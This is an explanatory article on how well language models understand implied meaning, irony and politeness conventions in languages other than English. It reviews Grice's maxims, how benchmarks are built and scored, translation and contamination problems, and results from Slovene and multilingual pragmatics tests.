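# How well language models understand implied meaning, irony and emoji outside English

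## What pragmatic understanding is and how it depends on language and culture

Pragmatics is the study of what speakers mean in context, beyond the literal meaning of their words. A person who answers "Are you coming to the party?" with "I have to work" means no without saying so. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to interpret implied meaning like this when they answer messages, translate letters or sort online comments. They have learned mostly from English text, and researchers have mostly tested them in English. Tests in English do not establish how well the models interpret hints, irony and emoji in Hindi, Mandarin or Yoruba, because much of what people use to understand a hint is specific to a language or community.

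### Literal and intended meaning

The party example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, which builds on the work of the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice coined the word "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating. The difference between stating and suggesting affects whether the friend has lied. She has lied if she has no work to do, but if she does have work and plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled the other person without lying.

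Grice observed that conversation is normally cooperative. People expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and these four expectations are the Gricean maxims. A speaker who quietly breaks a maxim may be deceiving the listener. But when the speaker breaks it openly, or "flouts" it, the listener can assume that the speaker is still cooperating and try to work out the purpose of the remark.

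Grice gave an example for each maxim. For truthfulness, a man whose friend has leaked his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story and can tell he doesn't believe it. For informativeness, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy post in a letter that mentions only good English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more, so the letter implies that the student is bad at philosophy. For relevance, a guest at a tea party insults an absent woman, and after an awful silence another guest remarks on the fine summer, implying that the insult was out of place. For clarity, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" instead of "sang", which implies that the performance was dreadful.

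According to Grice, listeners work out what a speaker implies from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the conversational maxims, the context, and background knowledge. They assume that the speaker has access to all of this too.

Grice wanted to show that following the maxims is rational, much as it is rational to hand a mechanic four screws when the job needs four. Critics doubt that reasoning is enough to work out implicatures. If it were, a good reasoner who knew the vocabulary could do so in any language. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do, supposedly because the speaker would otherwise have used the stronger word "all". But "several" is also stronger than "some", and nobody takes the sentence to deny that several athletes smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that a listener who hears an obviously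 false remark may realize it has a hidden meaning but not know which one, since the speaker could be using irony or metaphor.

Philosophers such as Wayne Davis, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone give a larger role to convention, meaning common, partly arbitrary practices that new speakers learn from existing ones. The broad forms of implicature, including irony, occur in all known languages. But when a phrase's implied meaning comes from convention, both newcomers and machines have to learn it from the people who use the phrase.

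### Irony, indirect requests and polite formulas

Irony is saying something whose intended meaning is opposed to, or far from, its literal meaning. Sarcasm is irony used to criticise or mock a target. Țurcan and Filik (2016), in *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with "The weather is great today!", said in pouring rain, and "You're early!", said to a colleague who arrives half an hour late. They cite two earlier studies that found an ironic comment in about 8% of conversational turns.

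Researchers define sarcasm and irony differently. According to *Sarcasm use in Turkish*, some treat them as the same thing, some treat sarcasm as a kind of irony, and others keep the two apart. Du, He and Chu (2024), in *Cross-cultural nuances in sarcasm comprehension*, also include sarcastic praise, such as telling a friend who has just won a tournament that he is hopeless at basketball. Two datasets labelled "sarcasm" may therefore contain rather different material.

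Listeners who miss irony can think the speaker is either sincere or lying. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children’s Comprehension of Irony* describes one study in which about 72% of children's responses to sarcastic remarks treated the speaker as deceptive. In another, most of the children who failed to detect the sarcasm thought the speaker was sincere, and 22% thought the speaker was lying. The two studies used different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

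People can recognize irony when the words clash with the circumstances or are exaggerated, or from the speaker's tone of voice or facial expression. Readers can't hear the tone or see the expression. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of tests in this field, that emoticons convey emotion and tone online. Emoji can do the same, but readers have to interpret them too.

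A speech act is an utterance that does something, such as requesting, promising or refusing. In an indirect speech act, the form of the sentence suggests one action but the speaker performs another. For example, "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability but usually works as a request. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test covering four Indian languages, gives the example of a mother who tells her son to get up by walking into his room at eleven in the morning and asking in Hindi whether today is a holiday.

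Politeness formulas are set phrases whose social function matters more than their content. They often protect what linguists call face, a person's standing in the eyes of others. A Punjabi host who says "nothing special was made" while serving a meal is making a ritual offer, and a Tamil host who asks a departing guest "What is the rush?" wants the guest to stay. Discourse particles are short words that don't change the stated facts but mark the speaker's attitude, or what the speaker thinks the listener knows or expects. A few English words work somewhat like this, such as "even" in "even Tom passed", which adds that his passing was surprising. German *doch*, which can remind listeners of something they ought to know, and Japanese *ne*, which invites agreement, have no consistent English equivalent.

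Communities also differ in how they judge a remark once they have understood it. In a study that Du and colleagues summarise, British and Chinese participants both found sarcasm more amusing than literal criticism, but the British participants also found it more polite, while the Chinese participants found it more aggressive. A model could correctly label a comment as sarcastic and still misjudge how hurtful it would be.

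In Du and colleagues' own experiment, 48 Chinese participants understood sarcasm less well than 48 American participants. The difficulty of reading a second language may explain part of the gap, because the Chinese participants were students in advanced English classes and the items appear to have been in English. Cultures that favour indirect speech also do not necessarily use more irony. *The importance of intonation for children's understanding of verbal irony* cites findings that people from individualistic cultures, which generally favour direct speech, use irony more than people from collectivistic ones.

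### Words, convention and situation

A reader may miss the point of a remark because they don't know the words, the convention or the facts of the situation. For example, Hindi speakers recognise the reply *dekhte hain, try karungi*, which Singh and colleagues translate as "Let's see, I'll try", as a polite way to refuse an invitation. Someone with weak Hindi might read *dekhte hain* word for word as "we are looking" and think the speaker is busy watching something. Someone who knows the words but not the convention will expect the speaker to come.

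A reader who knows both can still misunderstand. Suppose the speaker had explained a minute earlier that she very much wants to come but that it depends on a late train. Her "I'll try" is then sincere, but a reader who missed the explanation will take it as a refusal. In Grice's account, context can cancel an implicature that the words would normally carry.

A dictionary or a better vocabulary fixes the first error. Only experience of how people use the phrase fixes the second. The third requires more context, which a user can often supply in the prompt.

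Situation and convention are not always easy to separate. The Hindi word *kal* can mean yesterday or tomorrow, and its meaning depends mainly on the situation, because a reader needs the rest of the sentence and the day of speaking to work out the date. But suppose a customer in a clothes shop hears several prices and asks for *beech wala*, "the middle one". According to Singh and colleagues, any Hindi speaker understands this as the suit with the middle price, whatever order the seller mentioned them in. The reader needs to know both the prices, which are facts, and the convention of ranking by price. When a model picks the wrong suit, we can't tell from the answer alone which of the two it lacked.

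### How a language model picks up conventions

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation a little more probable. Repeating this over an enormous collection of text teaches the model grammar, facts and a good deal about how people talk.

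Researchers can measure how unlikely a word is under a language model by computing its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the preceding words. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. Singh and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models with this training did substantially better on English implicatures than models without it.

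"English-dominant" means that English makes up a far larger share of the training text than any other language. The training text therefore contains many more examples of hints and the reactions that follow them in English than in Tamil or Yoruba.

The quantity of text may not be the only problem. People often learn conventions without instruction, and schools teach irony and metaphor as elements of style but not the more ordinary kinds of implicature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes. Few texts therefore explain that "let's see" means no. A novel or forum thread may contain the reply without recording whether the guest turned up, and much hospitality, teasing and refusing happens aloud or in private messages that never enter a public collection. In South Asia, people also commonly type their languages informally in Latin letters and use two languages within one sentence or conversation,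 which is called code-mixing, as in *Dekhte hain, try karungi*. A corpus could contain a vast amount of formal Hindi but little of this informal writing.

*Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) discusses the philosopher Reto Gubelmann's view that the norms of language use leave traces in training data, which a model can in principle learn. If so, how many traces exist for each language is an empirical question. Gvoždiak worries that theories in Grice's tradition, which assume human speakers, may be a poor standard for judging predictive systems. A test can show that a model reaches the same interpretation as native speakers, but the score does not show whether the model got there by anything resembling the reasoning Grice described.

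### How tests work, and what counts as a right answer

Most tests use one of three formats. In multiple choice, the model reads a short scene and picks the best interpretation from a list. The list often includes a literal distractor, which is a wrong option based on the utterance's literal meaning. In labelling, the model assigns a category to a text, such as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". In free-answer tests, the model explains, replies or translates in its own words, and a person or another program judges the result. Free answers are the closest to ordinary use and the hardest to score consistently.

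A percentage score is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. With four equally likely options, it is 25%. *PILAPS* (2026), an English and Chinese test, has two to five options per item, so chance ranges from 50% to 20% depending on the question. In labelling tests, a program can also score well without understanding the texts if one label is much more common than the others. For *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of Yoruba texts, one annotator marked 31% of the items as sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would agree with that annotator on 69% of them.

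The human baseline is the score that native speakers get on the same test, and it is seldom 100%. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave native speakers 36 English items with two options each and analysed the answers of 20 of them. They averaged 92.1%, with 99.2% on sarcasm but only 79.2% on roundabout phrasings, such as calling intruders "the reason behind the passing of the victims" instead of saying they "killed" them. A model that scored 80% on each would match people on those phrasings but do much worse than them on sarcasm.

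How a model's answer is extracted may also affect its score. Kang asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, to choose an interpretation, and they scored 86.1% and 80.6%. For the older GPT-Neo (2021) and RoBERTa (2019), Kang instead checked which interpretation had the lower surprisal, and they scored 44.4% and 55.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because both the models and the method differed, it is unclear which caused the gap. All four models are now well out of date.

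Every score depends on gold labels, the answers that a dataset counts as correct, and people often disagree about what those should be. Grice expected this, because several explanations may reconcile a remark with the maxims, and what the speaker implied is then indeterminate. In *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), three trained students read each of 300 short English scenes and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. All three agreed on 14.3% of the scenes, and each chose a different emotion on 31.3%. In one scene where all three differed, a person left to cook yet again tells a sibling "it's fine, go ahead and go". The students chose sadness, surprise and joy, and an adjudicator settled on sadness.

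In 38 of the 94 scenes where all three readers chose different labels, they agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, so their disagreement was not entirely random. Still, the disagreement makes it harder to compare people with models. Chun and colleagues compare their best model result, 25%, with a human figure of 54%, but the human figure is the share of scenes where exactly two of the three readers agreed, not a score on the test. A closer equivalent is 61%, the rate at which an average reader matched the gold label, though even this overstates human accuracy because each reader's own vote helped set the label.

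Annotators disagree more when the categories are finer. For *Sarc7* (2025), four trained annotators sorted 690 sarcastic English lines into seven types, and a fifth then repeated the work. Deadpan, brooding and polite sarcasm were the hardest to label consistently. Annotators also disagree when they only have to decide whether a text is sarcastic. The three *Yor-Sarc* annotators called 31%, 41% and 46% of the same texts sarcastic. Interviews afterwards showed that they had recognised the same cues but wanted different amounts of evidence before deciding. A model that disagrees with such a gold label may have missed the irony, or it may only require more evidence than the majority of annotators did.

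## Why tests in other languages are scarce, and what it takes to build one

In early 2025, Ma and colleagues published a survey of 57 papers on datasets for testing pragmatics. Only 11 of the papers (19%) covered any language other than English. The count is approximate. They searched mainly the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and language, for work published by the end of 2024, and read only papers written in English, so they may have missed Chinese or Japanese datasets described in those languages. Some of the work they included has little to do with implied meaning. They meant to leave out papers that use "pragmatic" to mean "practical", but they cite two Chinese datasets whose titles use the word that way, both for turning questions into database queries.

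The non-English datasets in the survey also have little in common. They include German parliamentary debates with labels for speech acts, indirect answers to yes-or-no questions in French and Spanish, Turkish sentences with words like "some" and "all", Japanese number expressions, and French group chats with labels for each person's role in online bullying. These datasets can't show whether a model understands hints better in Turkish than in French. MultiPragEval (2024) is an exception, with the same questions in Korean, English, German and Chinese.

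### The count in 2026

At least seven more collections came out between May and November 2026. Three contain fixed expressions in many languages. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) collects idioms, *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) collects proverbs, and *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark* (2026) adds Polish and Ukrainian to earlier collections of euphemisms. The other four cover fewer languages. They are *VakyArth*, *PILAPS*, the Japanese test J-PragEval, introduced in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), and an English test that Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) released in three Slavic languages.

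| Source | Month in 2026 | Languages | Kind of meaning | Origin of the non-English items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark* | May | 7, including English | Euphemisms | Annotated texts |
| Almheiri and colleagues | June | 18 languages and dialects | Idioms | Native speakers, with dialogues drafted by GPT-5 |
| Vintar and colleagues | July | Slovene, Croatian, Czech | Irony, metaphor, humour | Adapted from English |
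| *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* | August | Japanese | Honorifics, omitted subjects, in-group reference, indirect refusals | Written by the researchers |
| Singh and colleagues | September | Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil, Malayalam | Five kinds, including implicature and speech acts | Native speakers |
| *PILAPS* | November | English, Mandarin | Eight kinds, including irony and indirect speech | 883 adapted from English, 60 based on a Chinese sitcom |
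| Chafik and colleagues | November | 12 languages and 18 varieties of Arabic | Proverbs | Written and oral sources, explained by native speakers |

The tests with the most languages are therefore the narrowest. A model may be able to explain a proverb by recalling a definition from its training text, but to understand a hint it has to interpret the words in a particular scene. The four tests that focus on what a speaker means in a scene cover only nine languages besides English. According to Singh and colleagues, no earlier work had tested pragmatics in any Indian language, although the four languages in their test together have more than 800 million speakers. African languages have had little attention too. *The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on Nigerian public discourse, notes that none of the 15 kinds of task in AfroBench, a collection of tests in African languages, covers pragmatics or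 speakers' intentions.

A large dataset can also cover languages unevenly. Chafik and colleagues' dataset has 39,838 proverbs, but about 65% are in some form of Arabic. It includes 5,650 Palestinian proverbs and 747 Hindi ones.

Tests of pragmatics are scarce partly because most languages have few tests of any kind. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The ten languages with the most digital resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, such as mathematics, translation and question answering. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically had tests for one to three, most often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. Languages with so few kinds of test seldom have one for irony.

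### Finding people to write and answer the questions

Few people can write these tests, because the work takes a native speaker who knows what an implicature is and can write wrong answers that are tempting but not defensible. Singh and colleagues relied on four writers for their 578 items, one for each language, all with graduate training in language technology. The whole team reviewed each item, but each language had only one native speaker, so the other reviewers of a Malayalam question presumably depended a good deal on its writer's translation. Adding a second native speaker for each language would have doubled the team.

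The cost of this work is hard to estimate. Of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited, only 17 included details of annotators' pay, and only eight included information on their background, such as where they came from or how much schooling they had. Researchers most often created the benchmarks themselves.

Language models can draft test items cheaply, but they help least in the languages that have the fewest tests. Almheiri and colleagues asked GPT-5 (2025) to write short dialogues and multiple-choice questions for each idiom, and native speakers then corrected them. For Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) and Yoruba, the native speakers had to rewrite almost all of the text. Drafting apparently went better in Egyptian Arabic, which has far more speakers. For *Beyond Understanding* (2025), GPT-4.1 (2025) wrote a sentence for each of 150 idioms, and one native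 speaker accepted, edited or replaced each sentence.

A test drafted by a model may also favour that model, because a model tends to generate text that it can easily predict. *PILAPS* used three models to adapt its items and excluded all three from the evaluation. Almheiri and colleagues drafted their test with GPT-5 and evaluated the closely related GPT-5.2, although their annotators' revisions should have reduced any advantage.

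Once the items exist, researchers need more native speakers to answer them and provide a human baseline. Without one, they can't tell whether a score of 70% reflects a poor model or poor questions. For *PILAPS*, ten native speakers of English and ten of Mandarin, all from the University of Cambridge, answered the 60 sitcom-based items in their own language. The team collected no baseline answers for the other 883 items in each language and treats the figures from the 60 as only a rough description.

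### What translation loses

Translation avoids most of this expense. One English test can be translated into thirty languages, and the scores seem comparable because the questions are the same. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each dataset once for every language it covers and found that 56% of these versions were translated from English, 36% were originally written in the language, and 8% were partly adapted. Translation was most common for European and East Asian languages. Original writing was most common for languages of sub-Saharan Africa, where local researchers have built several collections from scratch.

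A mathematics problem usually keeps its meaning in translation, but a hint may depend on an idiom or a pun that the new language lacks. If the translator renders it literally, native speakers may find the remark odd and miss the hint, and a model may get the question wrong because of the translation.

*PILAPS* tried to prevent this by adapting its items. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each adapted the 165 purpose-written items into Chinese, and were told to keep the point of the remark and change names, places and idioms where necessary. Annotators scored the three versions for fluency, accuracy and how well they followed the instructions, then revised the best one by hand. *PILAPS* still dropped five English jokes because their puns had no Chinese counterpart. The remaining jokes work in both languages, so they do little to test whether a model understands wordplay that exists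 only in Chinese.

Tests translated from English also miss features that English lacks, because the original has no questions about them. In one part of J-PragEval, a junior employee speaks to a client's senior manager, and the model has to complete the sentence with a verb form of the right politeness. The wrong options mean the same thing and differ only in register. Another part uses *ageru* and *kureru*, which both translate as "give". Speakers use *kureru* when someone gives something to them or to their own group, and *ageru* when the gift goes the other way.

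### Two tests in Slovene

In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2026) describe in detail how they adapted two existing tests into Slovene. The larger, SloPragEval, has 300 items and comes from MultiPragEval. Each item describes a short scene that ends in a remark, followed by five possible interpretations. The items are divided equally into five groups. In each of the first four, the speaker flouts a different Gricean maxim, and in the fifth, the speaker means exactly what they say. The smaller, SloPragMega, has 105 items (50 on irony, 30 on metaphor and 25 on humour) from PragMega, an English test that psychologists wrote for people.

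Master's students in translation and digital linguistics translated the items, revised each other's work and voted online on difficult cases. Brglez and Vintar then revised everything several more times. Many items needed only new names and settings, but others needed a new remark or a new story.

In one PragMega item, Mark asks his mother what she thinks of his new girlfriend, and she replies, "This young lady is 100% polyester." The right answer is that the girlfriend's behaviour was not very natural. In the Slovene version, the mother says *Igra se slepe miši* (literally "She's playing blind mice"), and the right answer is that the girlfriend's behaviour was not entirely sincere. The literal distractors also had to change, from the girlfriend wearing polyester clothes or consisting of polyester to her being blind, pretending to be blind, or liking to play hide-and-seek with children.

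The Slovene item reads naturally, but it may test a slightly different skill. "100% polyester" is not a standard English way to describe a person, so the reader has to work out that the synthetic fabric stands for artificial behaviour. *Slepe miši* is the Slovene name for blind man's buff, and playing it is a set phrase for deceiving people. A reader who knows the phrase doesn't have to interpret a metaphor. A model that interprets new metaphors equally well in both languages could still do well on the English item and badly on the Slovene one because it had never learned the phrase.

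The translators had to change one of the jokes even more. In the English original, a school confirms that its founder, a famous French mime, has died, and the doctor says, "He went quietly", which can mean both that he died peacefully and that he made no noise. The Slovene word for "quietly", *potiho*, does not have both meanings, and French mimes and schools founded by one person are unfamiliar in Slovenia. The translators chose the Slovene phrase *brez cirkusa*, "without a circus", which also means "without a fuss", and wrote a new story around it. A well-known circus troupe has dismissed two clowns on suspicion of theft, a journalist asks whether it went peacefully, and the spokeswoman replies that they left without a circus. Little of the original joke survives except two of the distractors, one in which someone slips on a banana peel and one about how much people will miss those who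 have gone.

SloPragEval had a further problem because its English source, MultiPragEval, was itself a translation. MultiPragEval's items were written in Korean, then machine-translated into English, German and Chinese and corrected by people. Brglez and Vintar found English items with unnatural phrasing and cultural references that made little sense. In some, the translators had adapted the remark but not the answer options. The Slovene team sometimes had to machine-translate the other language versions to find out what an item was supposed to mean.

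One of their published examples shows how this can go wrong. Emily, who lives in the Middle East, returns to the United States and spends her summer holiday at a forest resort. When a friend asks how she liked it, she says, "It was so green." Her reply is meant to flout the maxim of informativeness, presumably because she mentions the greenery and nothing she enjoyed, and the first answer option is that the holiday was unsatisfactory. But someone who lives in a dry country might well say this as praise. Another option, that Emily is disappointed because she went to "a forest beach instead of a beach", hardly makes sense. In the Slovene version, Ema lives in a city and stays in a cabin in the forests of Pokljuka, and the odd option now says she is disappointed that she went to a nature park instead of the seaside. Her remark is the same, and a reader could still take it as praise.

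### How people and models scored

To find out how native speakers would do on SloPragEval, Brglez and Vintar recruited volunteers through social media. They emailed each one 50 randomly chosen items, without explaining maxims or the test's purpose, and kept the items off the open web to prevent leaks. They got back 57 of the 79 questionnaires they sent, which gave them at least six answers to every item. (The figure of 79 participants in their workshop slides (2026) is the number of questionnaires sent.) They then combined the answers into six complete sets and scored each set as if one person had taken the whole test.

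People averaged 0.85 (85%), and guessing would score 0.20. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat, both from August 2025, and four open models from 2024 and 2025, which anyone can download and run. The table gives the results with the instructions in Slovene.

| | Truthfulness | Informativeness | Relevance | Clarity | Literal remarks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
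| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| GaMS 27B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

With English instructions and the scenes still in Slovene, GPT-5 scored 0.82 and the open models scored between 0.51 and 0.79. Brglez and Vintar describe GPT-5 as practically on par with people, which is fair for the average. The four-point gap is about ten of the 240 scored questions. But GPT-5 did clearly worse than people when a speaker said too little or too much, scoring 15 points lower on those items. That is about seven questions if the 240 divide evenly among the five groups, which is too few for a precise estimate, but GPT-5-chat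 and all the open models also scored below people there.

People missed a third of the items that flout the maxim of clarity. Some of those remarks may be hard to interpret in any language. Translation from Korean through English to Slovene may have muddled others, and some may have a gold label that most Slovenes would reject. GPT-5 also scored 0.67 on these items, but it may not have missed the same ones.

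GPT-5 scored 0.99 on SloPragMega, getting every metaphor and joke right and 96% of the irony items. The open models averaged between 0.65 and 0.87 with Slovene instructions. Their scores varied most on jokes, from 0.42 for GaMS, which had extra training on Slovene, to 0.78 for Gemma 3. Brglez and Vintar collected a human baseline only for SloPragEval, so nobody knows how well Slovenes would do on SloPragMega, the smaller test. SloPragMega is also now so easy that it can barely distinguish GPT-5 from a stronger model.

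### Pivoting through English

Brglez and Vintar give two reasons why the models' scores may be too high, and the first is pivoting through English. Many Slovene items still follow their source closely. A model that has learned from English text that faint praise suggests disappointment can apply the same pattern to Ema's cabin in Pokljuka without having learned anything about how Slovenes hint. Pivoting would raise the model's score on adapted items above its score on native ones, where the conventions may differ. The right answer is still useful to a Slovene who asked the question, but the model may do worse on hints that English speakers don't use.

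One way to check would be to score the lightly adapted items separately from those the translators rewrote around a Slovene phrase. Brglez and Vintar don't report such a split. GPT-5's perfect scores on metaphors and jokes suggest that it wasn't relying on English alone, since English knowledge would not supply the double meaning of *brez cirkusa*. However, the multiple-choice format may have helped. Even if the phrase about blind mice wasn't in its training data, a model could still rule out the options in which the girlfriend is blind, pretends to be blind or plays with children, leaving only two.

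Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested the effect of English more directly, though with reasoning questions instead of hints. Native speakers wrote more than 1,000 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, then translated the mathematical and cultural ones into English. Models did much better in English on mathematics problems with local content, but about equally well in both languages on cultural reasoning questions. English seems to have helped them calculate without giving them the local knowledge they lacked. The mathematics result may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so scores would tend to rise on a second attempt in any language. The best model at the time, a version of OpenAI's o3-pro (2025), answered 49% of the full set correctly.

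### Leaked questions

Brglez and Vintar also warn about contamination, where test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. Contamination raises a model's score without improving its understanding. It also makes the model look closer to human performance than it is when the comparison is with people who have never seen the test.

The two researchers published the answers to 60 of the SloPragEval items and withheld the answers to the other 240. For SloPragMega, they published the answers to five items and withheld 100. This prevents a model from learning the withheld answers in Slovene, but the English sources were already in circulation. Having memorised the English answer about the polyester girlfriend would help a model little in Slovene, because the translators changed the remark and the options. Memorised answers would help more on items where the translators changed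 only the names.

Uppadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models trained on the English version of a test also got inflated scores on its translations. They then used another model to write nine paraphrases of each question in nine multilingual datasets, and compared how seven recent models did on the original and the paraphrases. A model that does reliably better on the original wording was probably trained on it. They found signs of this in 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, an older test of recognising paraphrases, and in 45.5% for MGSM, a mathematics test. For the newer tests INCLUDE and MILU, the figures were 1.0% and 0.0%. None of the nine datasets tests pragmatics, but pragmatics tests such as PragMega and MultiPragEval may also end up in training data as they age.

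These contamination checks are unreliable, especially outside English. Earlier studies found contamination with the translation test Flores in all seven models they examined, whereas the paraphrase method detected it in only 1.2% of combinations. Uppadhyay and colleagues also tried a quiz in which a model must pick the original question from slightly altered copies. On PAWS-X, models picked it 47.6% of the time in English and 30.1% in other languages, where guessing would give 20%. The English questions may have leaked more widely, or the quiz may work less well in other languages, because in some of them the altered copies were too similar to the original for anyone to tell apart.

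When comparing languages, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. If a model has memorised the English items and the advantage stays in English, its English score rises and it seems worse at Slovene, relative to English, than it really is. If the advantage carries over to the translation, both scores rise, which may hide a real weakness in Slovene. Few developers publish enough to show which has happened. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Only three included any results on contamination, and none of those covered leakage from one language to another.

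In July 2026, Vintar and colleagues published all 105 SloPragMega items in Slovene, Croatian and Czech alongside the English originals, 420 items in total, with the answer keys in the same download. GPT-5 scored 0.99 before the release, so these files cannot explain its score. Models trained since then may have had both the questions and the answers in their training data.

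## Tests that put the same items in several languages

Suppose a model picks the right interpretation of 90% of the hints in an English test and 75% of those in a Chinese one. It may be worse at Chinese, or the Chinese questions may be harder. A matched test asks the same questions in each language. If only the language changes, a difference in scores should show that the model handles one language better than the other.

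In practice, other things often change along with the language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* how large the resulting error can be, even in mathematics. They tested models on MGSM, a set of 250 school problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 (2025) solved 97.6% of them in English but only 80.0% in French. More than half of that gap came from the scoring program, which was written for English number formats and misread French answers such as "2.000" for two thousand. Some translations were also wrong. In one German problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", which changes the calculation. After the team fixed the scoring and the questions, the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2, or three questions.

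Their method guaranteed some of that improvement, because they retranslated the questions that most strong models had failed and kept revising the translations until models could solve them. Fixing the number formats alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, which is a cleaner result.

The same repair would be risky in a test of hints. When every model misses a translated hint, the translation may be bad, or the models may all lack the convention behind it. Retranslating until they succeed could hide the weakness the test was meant to find. Leaving the translations alone is no better, since many may be flawed. For *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), annotators checked 100 Google translations of English figurative expressions into each of French, Japanese and Hindi. They judged 13% of the French, 21% of the Japanese and 40% of the Hindi translations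 inaccurate, and 17% to 20% in each language culturally irrelevant.

### MultiPragEval and the source-language advantage

*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models understand implicature, using the same questions in four languages. The team expanded 120 Korean questions from its earlier work to 300, then translated them into English, German and Chinese.

In one Korean item, a visitor asks why there are so many mandarins in the kitchen, and the host replies that his uncle lives on Jeju, an island famous for them. The right answer is that the uncle sent the fruit. The English version has oranges and an uncle in Florida, and the Chinese version has raisins and an uncle in Xinjiang. In the German version the kitchen is full of wine, and the uncle "runs a vineyard in Freiburg". This adaptation is sensible, but it makes the item easier, because the reply mentions the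 vineyard and a German reader doesn't need to know what Freiburg produces.

The table shows seven of the 15 models, all long out of date. The scores cover the 240 items that involve one of the four maxims, and guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Korean | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 87.1 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 81.3 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
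| Mistral Large (2024) | 65.6 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 63.3 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 48.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B (2024) | 49.7 | 53.3 | 43.1 | 50.0 |
| Solar 10.7B (2023) | 49.0 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 38.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 | 43.6 |

The largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all scored higher in Korean than in English, although they were surely trained on far more English. Of the other 12 models, only Llama 2 13B scored higher in Korean, and its Korean answers varied a lot between runs. Even Solar, from the Korean company Upstage, scored ten points lower in Korean than in English.

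One explanation is that models do better in the language the questions were first written in because translation damaged the other versions (a source-language advantage). This would also explain why only the strongest models showed the advantage, since a weak model may know too little Korean to benefit from a well-written Korean question.

Park and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, along with the possibility that the 120 older Korean questions had entered the models' training data. That second possibility is unlikely for two of the three models, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, because the versions tested date from February 2024 and the paper with the older questions came out that March. Those two models could have been trained on the questions only if the questions had circulated before the paper came out.

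One type of question gives some evidence that translation into English damaged the items. Every item offers "none of the above", which is sometimes the right answer. On the items where it is, Claude 3 Opus scored 93% in English but only 71% in Korean, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90% and 75%. Their higher overall scores in Korean must therefore come from questions where one of the interpretations is right. If translation had blurred some of the hints, the intended interpretation would look less convincing in English, and models would choose "none of the above" more often. They would then score lower on most questions and higher on the few where nothing fits. However, the models may have been more reluctant to choose "none of the above" in Korean for reasons unrelated to the hints.

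The advantage is also small. Claude 3 Opus's two-point lead amounts to about five questions. GPT-4 Turbo's six-point lead amounts to about 14 questions, but its answers were less consistent across three runs in Korean than in the other languages.

Park and colleagues didn't collect native speakers' scores in the four languages, which could have settled the matter. If Koreans had also outscored English speakers, the questions would probably be the cause. The nearest substitute is Brglez and Vintar's Slovene baseline of about 82% on the four maxims, which is below Claude 3 Opus's score in Korean.

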